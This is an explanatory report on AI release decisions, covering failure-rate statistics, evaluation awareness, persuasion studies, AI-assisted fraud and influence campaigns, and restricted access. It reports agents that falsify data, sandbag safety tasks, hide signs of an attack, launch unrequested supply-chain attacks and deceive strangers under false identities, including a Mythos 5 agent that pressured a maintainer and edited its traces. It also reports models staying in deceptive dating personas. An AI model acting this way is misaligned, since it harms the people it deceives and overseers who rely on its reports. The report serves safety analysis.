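A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million sessions. A developer would need about three million runs without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million. How much a given failure rate matters depends on the type of failure, since 3,000 deleted customer databases would be far worse than 3,000 harmless repeated commands.

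Results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, show that a test with few runs can easily miss a problem. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. With only 100 runs of GPT-6 Astra, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs of one task provide little evidence about how a model behaves on other tasks. OpenAI similarly said that GPT-6 Astra's clean result in the hacking exercise was limited evidence about anything else, because the test covered only two forbidden targets in unusually hard exercises.

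### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The model might behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

Models now commonly mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, according to OpenAI. The figure was lower in the replayed coding tasks, at 9.6%, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had expressed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer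 serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, though a model can also recognise a test without writing so. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

In its December post, OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they will be graded. It found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect the opposite. Part of the gap seems to come from what a model believes a test is for. For instance, a model might treat a locked file in a test as a puzzle it is supposed to solve, but leave a real customer's locked file alone.

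OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. A developer can therefore use such tests to judge which of two models is more careful, but shouldn't treat the failure rate in a test as a forecast of the rate in real use. The finding that tests make models look worse than they are concerns warnings and may not hold for other behaviour. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that GPT-6 Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety-related tasks, according to Transformer, an AI news publication. One way to check such suspicions is to monitor a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT-6 Astra that this has become less dependable.

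### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release for a kind of misbehaviour already seen in other models. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed accidental. The simulation had no connection to a real network, and other language models imitated outside responses. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install.

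Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked for them and the targets were outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

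Several conditions make the result less alarming than it sounds. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this behaviour. The model may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considered the main limitation. The instructions also mattered. In results that OpenAI published earlier in September, GPT-6 Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions are therefore an easy and effective protection, although at the lower rate a million runs would still produce about 4,000 cases.

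The simulation alone may not explain the result. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test, with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had also escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents don't prove that GPT-6 Astra would do the same outside a simulation, but AISI thought it possible.

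GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. Help Net Security reports that it received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Training an agent to ask first is therefore of limited use unless a person answers.

The result also conflicts with OpenAI's hacking exercise, in which GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target and GPT-5.6 Sol did so more than half the time. Both tests gave the models a reason to attack something off-limits during a hard task, but the models ranked in opposite order. This may partly be because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of what it starts. But AISI also found more unauthorised activity of other kinds from GPT-6 Astra, so ability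 probably isn't the whole explanation. A developer relying only on its own exercise would have concluded that the problem was gone.

### What repairs each flaw

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests and to respect restrictions. The company also added protections against misuse, set up monitoring to stop unauthorised actions, and limited access to the most advanced hacking functions. Restricted access would not have prevented AISI's incident, because AISI's testers were authorised to use the agents that acted against real people.

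| Flaw | What repairs it | What restricting access does | What restricting access does not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards against a malicious user | Training on new jailbreaks, classifiers, limits on repeated attempts | Keeps out many people who would misuse the model and makes the rest easier to trace | Stop a vetted user who turns malicious, or a thief with a stolen account |
| Weak safeguards against planted instructions | Training against prompt injection, approval for important actions, limits on what the agent can reach | Reduces the number of agents an attacker can target | Keep hostile text out of the pages and e-mails that a trusted user's agent reads |
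| Misalignment | Changes to training, clear instructions, narrow permissions, monitoring that can stop the agent | Reduces the number of sessions in which the model could misbehave, and makes close supervision easier | Change how the model behaves for an honest user, or inside the company that made it |

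## Testing how well a model persuades

Persuasion is harder to measure than hacking. A hacking test has a clear result, because the model either gets into the network or doesn't. But people change their minds for many reasons unrelated to the model, so researchers have to separate its influence from everything else and then judge whether the change would matter outside the experiment.

### How researchers measure persuasion

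In a typical experiment, people rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a political statement. They then chat with a model instructed to change their view, and rate the statement again. Ratings can change just because people have thought about the subject or answered carelessly, so researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that chats about something unrelated.

*persuasive effect = average final rating after a persuasive chat − average final rating after a neutral chat*

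Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the first group ends at 51 while the control group ends at 42. The first group rose by 11 points, but the effect is 9 points because the control group also rose by 2.

That figure alone doesn't measure marginal risk, since a campaign could already hire people to persuade others. Some experiments therefore include human persuaders as a baseline. Others measure behaviour as well as opinion, because people may tell a researcher they agree but be unwilling to give away money.

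An effect of 9 points doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, and a person who goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees. To find out how many people changed sides, researchers have to count those who crossed the midpoint or ask people how they would vote.

### Models against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at AISI. In the first three experiments, British participants each discussed one of ten policy proposals by text and were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The persuasive chats in these experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes.

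The researchers gave the humans every encouragement. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The models' lead, in points |
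|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised the debaters' effect by only about one point, which could have been chance. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

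The models' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information they can supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. A developer could make a chatbot less persuasive by making it slow and terse, but that would also make it worse at useful tasks such as explaining a tax form.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years raised them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with an interval from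 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

These results come from typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they might do better, and the chat software stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. The stakes were also low, and somebody who gives away 20 pence of a bonus might still refuse to hand over her savings.

### What makes a model more persuasive

A developer needs to know which of its own choices increase persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the listener. The gains below come from their paper, and Hackenburg and colleagues give most of the starting points in the version accepted by the journal *Science*:

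| Change | Effect before the change, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The persuasion training that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's views. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the most promising. This method made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time. Withholding a large model therefore gives limited protection against a determined propagandist with modest resources.

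Ordinary updates can affect persuasiveness as much as increases in model size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. A developer that tests persuasion only when it releases a bigger model could miss such an increase.

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Persuasion training lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. With every setting chosen for maximum effect, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

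The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones. But people are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought it had lied.

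The small gain from personal information is surprising, because many people fear that models will tailor arguments to each listener's weak spots. The best-known evidence for that fear comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant towards its side. This means that if a human and GPT-4 debated the same person and one was more persuasive, it would be GPT-4 about 64% of the time. It doesn't mean that 81% more people moved.

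Without the details, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did better with the details than without them, but that claim rested on a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), so the experiment does not show that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These findings cover only tailoring based on a few facts from a questionnaire, and a chatbot that had read someone's e-mail for a year would know much more.

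### What a few points could mean in an election

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots could persuade voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the think tank AEI, puts that shift at about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

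Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. After the chats, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when it had to avoid facts and evidence.

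A rough calculation shows what this could do to a result:

*extra votes = people who finish the chat × rise in the chance of voting for the candidate × share of the effect left on election day*

Suppose a campaign gets 50,000 people to finish a chat, and each becomes 2.1 percentage points more likely to vote for its candidate. The candidate gains about 1,050 votes if the election is the next day, or about 350 if only a third of the effect remains by election day. Even if every extra vote came from the rival, the gap between the two candidates would shrink by at most 2,100 votes. That could decide a very close race but would not change the result of most others.

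How many people would finish the chat outside a study is the hardest number to estimate, because researchers pay their participants and a voter at home can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. But hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, so a company that biased its own chatbot would not need to recruit anyone.

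### How long the effect lasts

About a third of the effect in the American voter study remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research in *Nature*. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

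A campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election needs the effect to last only until they vote, and a fraudster only until the transfer goes through. The follow-ups also measure only the effect that remains after one or a few conversations that participants were paid to have. Nobody knows whether the effect would build up over daily conversations with the same chatbot or whether people would stop listening.

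Competition could reduce the effect too. In these experiments nobody argued the other side, whereas a real voter hears from rival campaigns, newspapers and relatives. If both parties used equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out, but it would not if only one party could afford the best model.

### Whether a label weakens it

Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not make them less likely to be persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read messages about public policy with a label naming an AI author, a label naming a human author, or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, although nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

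Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. People can call an argument weak and still be moved by it, which may explain part of the disagreement. The American voters also knew an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it still persuaded some of them.

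People may care more about whose side a chatbot is on than about whether it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. A label that names the campaign paying for a chatbot might therefore reduce its persuasiveness more than one that says "AI". Labels are still worth having for honesty's sake, but a developer shouldn't count them as a safeguard against persuasion, partly because a dishonest user would leave them off.

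### Why persuasion is hard to restrict

A harmful request for persuasion can look just like an ordinary one, as with the health department and the fraudster. The instruction that worked best in the 2025 experiments was to argue with plenty of facts and evidence, which a teacher or a charity would also ask for.

Signs of abuse usually appear outside any single request, such as false identities, large numbers of similar messages, or a model posing as a human. Developers can catch some of these signs by monitoring accounts, but only when the model runs on their own servers. Agents that run fraud and influence campaigns leave more of these signs.

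Limiting access to chosen customers can work well for hacking tools, because a security firm that gets a model early can repair software that everyone uses. But giving a political party early access to a persuasive model only gives it an advantage over its rivals. Having the model refuse to make certain arguments raises a similar problem, because a company that decides which positions its model will defend is taking part in the debate. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same worry about the power of suppliers, but also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

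Misalignment is a stronger reason for caution. Developers often rely on a person to approve an agent's risky actions, and an agent that can out-argue a world champion debater might persuade that person to approve them. Restricting who can use the model wouldn't help, because the person being persuaded might be the developer's own employee. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so these experiments don't show that models would try this without being told to.

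### Where the policies differ

OpenAI used to rate its models for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its High and Critical thresholds. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It did not rate GPT-6.2 Astra for persuasion.

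Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches that level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could plausibly result. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. OpenAI signed the code, so it became obliged to assess manipulation in Europe a few months after dropping the category from its own framework.

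There are good reasons for OpenAI's choice. A capability threshold works best for harm that is sudden, severe and hard to reverse, such as an epidemic, but most of the measured change in opinion fades within months. It's also unclear where to set the threshold, because no experiment shows that a model becomes dangerous at 10 points, or at 20. A model could also get the same score by teaching unpopular facts very well.

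But an election result stands even after voters' opinions drift back. And a company that drops persuasion from its release policy has less reason to notice when an update makes its model more persuasive and less accurate, as happened with GPT-4o. Google DeepMind's definition avoids some of the difficulty because it focuses on severe harm in high-stakes situations. An average shift in opinion among paid volunteers can't establish whether a model could cause such harm.

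The evidence for measuring persuasion before every major update is stronger than the evidence for withholding a model because of its persuasion score. A useful test would compare the new version, the old version and trained humans on the same issues, count the false claims, and contact the participants again a month later. It should also measure how often the model persuades someone responsible for approving an agent's actions to approve something the rules forbid.

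## Agents used for fraud and influence campaigns

A persuasive chatbot can only influence people who talk to it. A fraudster also has to find those people, keep each conversation going for weeks, remember what everybody said and get them to pay. An agent can do most of this. It can search for suitable targets, write to thousands of them at once, keep notes on each person, use several identities, and decide what to do next based on their replies.

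Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an agent that impersonated a real activist on the messaging service Telegram. Anthropic linked the agent's operators to an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the contacts realised that an AI was involved. The operators also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

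### The stages of a fraud and of a campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) divides a typical fraud into three stages: making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. It describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. The scammers made contact through fake profiles on messaging services, then built trust with romantic talk or promises of guaranteed returns. They also asked for secrecy and set urgent deadlines. Finally, they told their targets to pay a deposit to release winnings, or a fine for an invented crime.

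Scammers often choose their targets carefully. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier network that looked for American doctors in their 40s by replying to their social media posts about golf. An agent could do this search all day. It is less help with collecting the money, because the fraudster needs somewhere to receive it and a bank may block the payment.

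The operators of an influence campaign first choose an audience and a message. They then invent sources that look independent, such as journalists, local news sites or ordinary citizens, and produce material in their names. Agents make all of this much cheaper. But the material still has to reach real people, and most known campaigns failed at that step.

### Why cheap contacts matter

A fraudster's profit depends on how often a contact succeeds, how much each success brings in, and what each contact costs:

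*expected profit per contact = chance of success × money gained from a success − cost of the contact*

An AI agent can make a fraud profitable without being more persuasive than the person it replaces, because it lowers the cost of each contact. Suppose one contact in 1,000 succeeds and yields $2,000, so that each contact brings in $2 on average. A fraudster who pays a person $5 per contact loses an average of $3 each time, while one who uses an agent at $0.10 per contact gains $1.90.

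Lower costs also change who is worth targeting. At $5 per contact, the fraudster breaks even with one success in 400 attempts, but at $0.10 he needs only one in 20,000. He can also target people with much less money. Anthropic says automation has the same effect in hacking, making "previously marginal targets viable".

Defenders can use the same sum. Suppose a fraudster pays $20 for each new account, and the developer closes it after a certain number of contacts. Separately, banks might stop nine out of ten of the payments:

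| Situation | Average value of a contact | Cost of a contact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the work | $2.00 | $5.00 | −$3.00 |
| An agent does the work | $2.00 | $0.10 | $1.90 |
| Agent; accounts closed after 10 contacts | $2.00 | $2.10 | −$0.10 |
| Agent; accounts closed after 100 contacts | $2.00 | $0.30 | $1.70 |
| Agent; banks stop nine payments in ten | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
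| Agent; accounts closed after 100 contacts and banks stop nine payments in ten | $0.20 | $0.30 | −$0.10 |

Slow account closures and the banks' checks make the fraud unprofitable only when combined. But a measure can be worthwhile even if the fraud stays profitable. The banks' checks alone would cut the number of victims per 100,000 contacts from 100 to 10, though the fraudster could offset this by contacting more people.

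Real costs vary more than this. The Cambodian network's records included workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. These are common signs of forced labour, though OpenAI could not establish each worker's circumstances. A gang that pays its workers almost nothing saves less by replacing them with an agent.

### Evidence on fraud

The best-known experiment on AI phishing used models that are now several generations old. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing e-mails to 101 volunteers. Some were written by an AI tool that first searched the web for information about the recipient. The link in these e-mails was clicked by 54% of recipients, the same share as for e-mails written by human experts. For generic phishing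 e-mails, the share was 12%.

The experiment suggests that AI could match an expert's success rate with a fraction of the labour, as in the sum above. But each group had only about 25 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the experts. People who click on a link also don't necessarily give up a password or transfer money. In a 2025 test that Heiding ran with the news agency Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on links in phishing e-mails written by chatbots. The chatbots could evidently write phishing e-mails that worked, but the test doesn't show that they did better than human scammers would have.

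The largest known real-world case of AI-run deception is a network of more than 20 dating apps, which Anthropic traced to a studio in China. The apps advertised that all their users were human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The personas had instructions never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. Users had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out.

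Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. At one message a minute per person, the same work would have taken nearly 500 full-time workers. The agents still couldn't run the whole deception alone. To make the apps seem genuine, the studio hired people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media.

Anthropic does not report how much users spent, so the case is strong evidence of scale but not of financial harm. It is also strong evidence that refusals are a weak safeguard against this kind of fraud. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, it noted the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway, including with users who had disclosed a serious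 illness.

Other cases are smaller or less certain. Judging by the scammers' messages, the Cambodian network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The scammers also wrote that victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes romance scams and fake legal services that used long-standing tactics. No published figure shows how much additional fraud AI has enabled.

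### Influence campaigns and how far they reached

Anthropic and OpenAI rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to Category 6. A higher category means wider exposure, not more changed minds. These are some of the campaigns that the two companies disclosed in September and October 2026:

| Campaign | What the operators used AI for | Category | Source |
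|---|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Internal reports, some fake material | 5 | CNA |
| Russian-run radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, contracts, scoring staff for loyalty | 4 | Anthropic |
| Iranian fake journalists | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 | Qazinform |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Headlines and stories in automatic batches | 3 | Anthropic |
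| French advertising agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 | Anthropic |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Targeting voters, managing about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Batches of 50 posts written to look spontaneous | 1 | Anthropic |

The campaigns that produced the most material did not reach the most people. The French agency had about 70 websites and more than 250 commenting accounts but attracted little visible interest from real readers, while the station in the Central African Republic already had listeners.

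The Russian campaign in Latin America is the first that OpenAI has placed in Category 5, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. It included a fake think tank whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from Poland.

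AI contributed little to that success. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of their work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also asked ChatGPT to find events they could claim credit for, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

The Iranian campaign shows the importance of distribution even more clearly, because the same operators tried two methods. They invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets. This effort was rated Category 4. They also posted large numbers of comments on social media. These got little engagement and were rated Category 2. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports OpenAI's view that AI made the two groups faster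 and more fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those used before generative AI.

Older campaigns often did worse. The main X account of one campaign, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets, according to OpenAI. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them. Another campaign had an account with 17,000 followers, but OpenAI suspected that the operators had taken it over from someone else.

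All this is fairly good evidence that text being cheap to produce isn't enough to attract an audience, but weaker evidence that influence agents are harmless. Anthropic disrupted several campaigns before they could find readers, and nobody can count the campaigns that no company noticed. Private conversations, like those of the fake activist on Telegram, can also strongly affect a few people without adding much to a campaign's measured audience.

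*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) forecasts much more harmful campaigns, in which groups of agents with lasting identities and shared goals infiltrate online communities, learn which messages work and create a false impression of public agreement. This is plausible because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and a swarm could imitate thousands of apparently independent people. Some elements of such a campaign already exist. One that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had about 300 fake influencer accounts, and its internal reports called their apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". But no case in the table had the effect that the paper predicts.

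### Deception without a malicious user

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had deceived real people without being asked to. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent other people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

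AISI noticed the agent only because its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the tests within about an hour and found no resulting harm. It wrote that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

The agent's behaviour counts as a safety flaw rather than misuse because AISI had asked it only to solve an exercise, and it deceived strangers to do so.

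Better instructions and working classifiers might well have prevented much of this misbehaviour. AISI had told the agents to hack, given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, without telling them to stay off the live internet or leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. A person hired to test a company's defences would not assume that the job included conning strangers, even if the instructions didn't forbid it. Agents need similar judgement because customers will also forget to write down some prohibitions.

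It is hard to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, which leaves nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. But those runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also doesn't know how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The case shows that an agent can start deceiving people on its own while doing a difficult task, so a developer has to test for deception even if it trusts every customer.

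### Where a release decision can help

None of the fraud and influence cases that Anthropic disclosed involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, so withholding those models would not have stopped the dating apps or the fake news sites. Stricter controls on the top models may have kept such users away, but the weaker models were good enough for their purposes. For fraud, the terms on which a developer offers its ordinary models matter at least as much as whether it releases the newest one.

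A ban is harder to evade when the provider knows who holds the account. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts, and the dating studio reached Claude through resellers that hid the real customer. Identity checks would have made both harder. They would have been less effective against the French advertising agency or the Istanbul technology company behind the Malaysian platform, because both were real businesses that could have identified themselves.

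A developer can also limit which actions an agent may take and how many. It might require a person's approval before an agent opens an account or writes to strangers, which would help against misaligned agents as well as fraudsters. Operators who connect the model to their own software can bypass the approval step, as the Bangladeshi operator could have done with his program for producing fake news. Limits on volume still apply to them, but honest businesses also send millions of messages, and a low limit for everyone would hurt them. Higher limits for customers who have explained their business would be a reasonable compromise.

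Comparing accounts can expose a scheme that no single chat reveals, such as thousands of personas given the same instruction to deny being automated. The French agency's websites seemed unrelated until Anthropic found that they shared a technical set-up. But these comparisons require the developer to store and examine its customers' activity, including that of the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

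No single company sees a whole operation. Operators may use different AI models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, and they reach their targets on another company's platform. Warnings between companies have already worked. A lead from WhatsApp started the investigation of the Cambodian network, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign. Anthropic passed its findings about the dating apps to Apple and Google, whose stores the apps had been built to fool. Banks could use similar warnings to hold suspicious payments while the victim can still get the money back.

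Most of the developer's measures against misuse stop working once a comparable open-weight model exists, because a fraudster can run that model without an account. A consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service had already set up the finished system to run on a local model, so it kept running after Anthropic banned him. Switching to an open-weight model need not make a campaign much less persuasive either, since researchers have already trained a small one to persuade about as well as GPT-4o.

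In the earlier calculation, suppose the open model costs $0.20 per contact instead of $0.10. A fraudster who loses his account then earns $1.80 per contact instead of $1.90, so the ban barely reduces his profit. Measures that don't depend on which model he uses still work. A messaging service can close fake accounts, a bank can delay a first payment to a stranger, and an editor can check that a new contributor exists.

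## Giving access to some users or some functions only

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to make a model fully available can still let some people use it, or let everyone use some of its functions. The main examples from 2026 involve models that are good at hacking.

### Named partners

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had picked, mainly because the model could exploit flaws as well as find them. The Decoder reported that in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also had no safeguards strong enough to keep that ability from criminals, and knew of no other developer that did.

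Project Glasswing, the programme for these partners, began with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they send to the model and $125 per million it generates.

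By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's June update gives no number for repairs, and describes checking, reporting and repairing the flaws as the new bottleneck. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer anyone is. A report describing an unrepaired flaw is also a risk, because someone who stole it could exploit the flaw.

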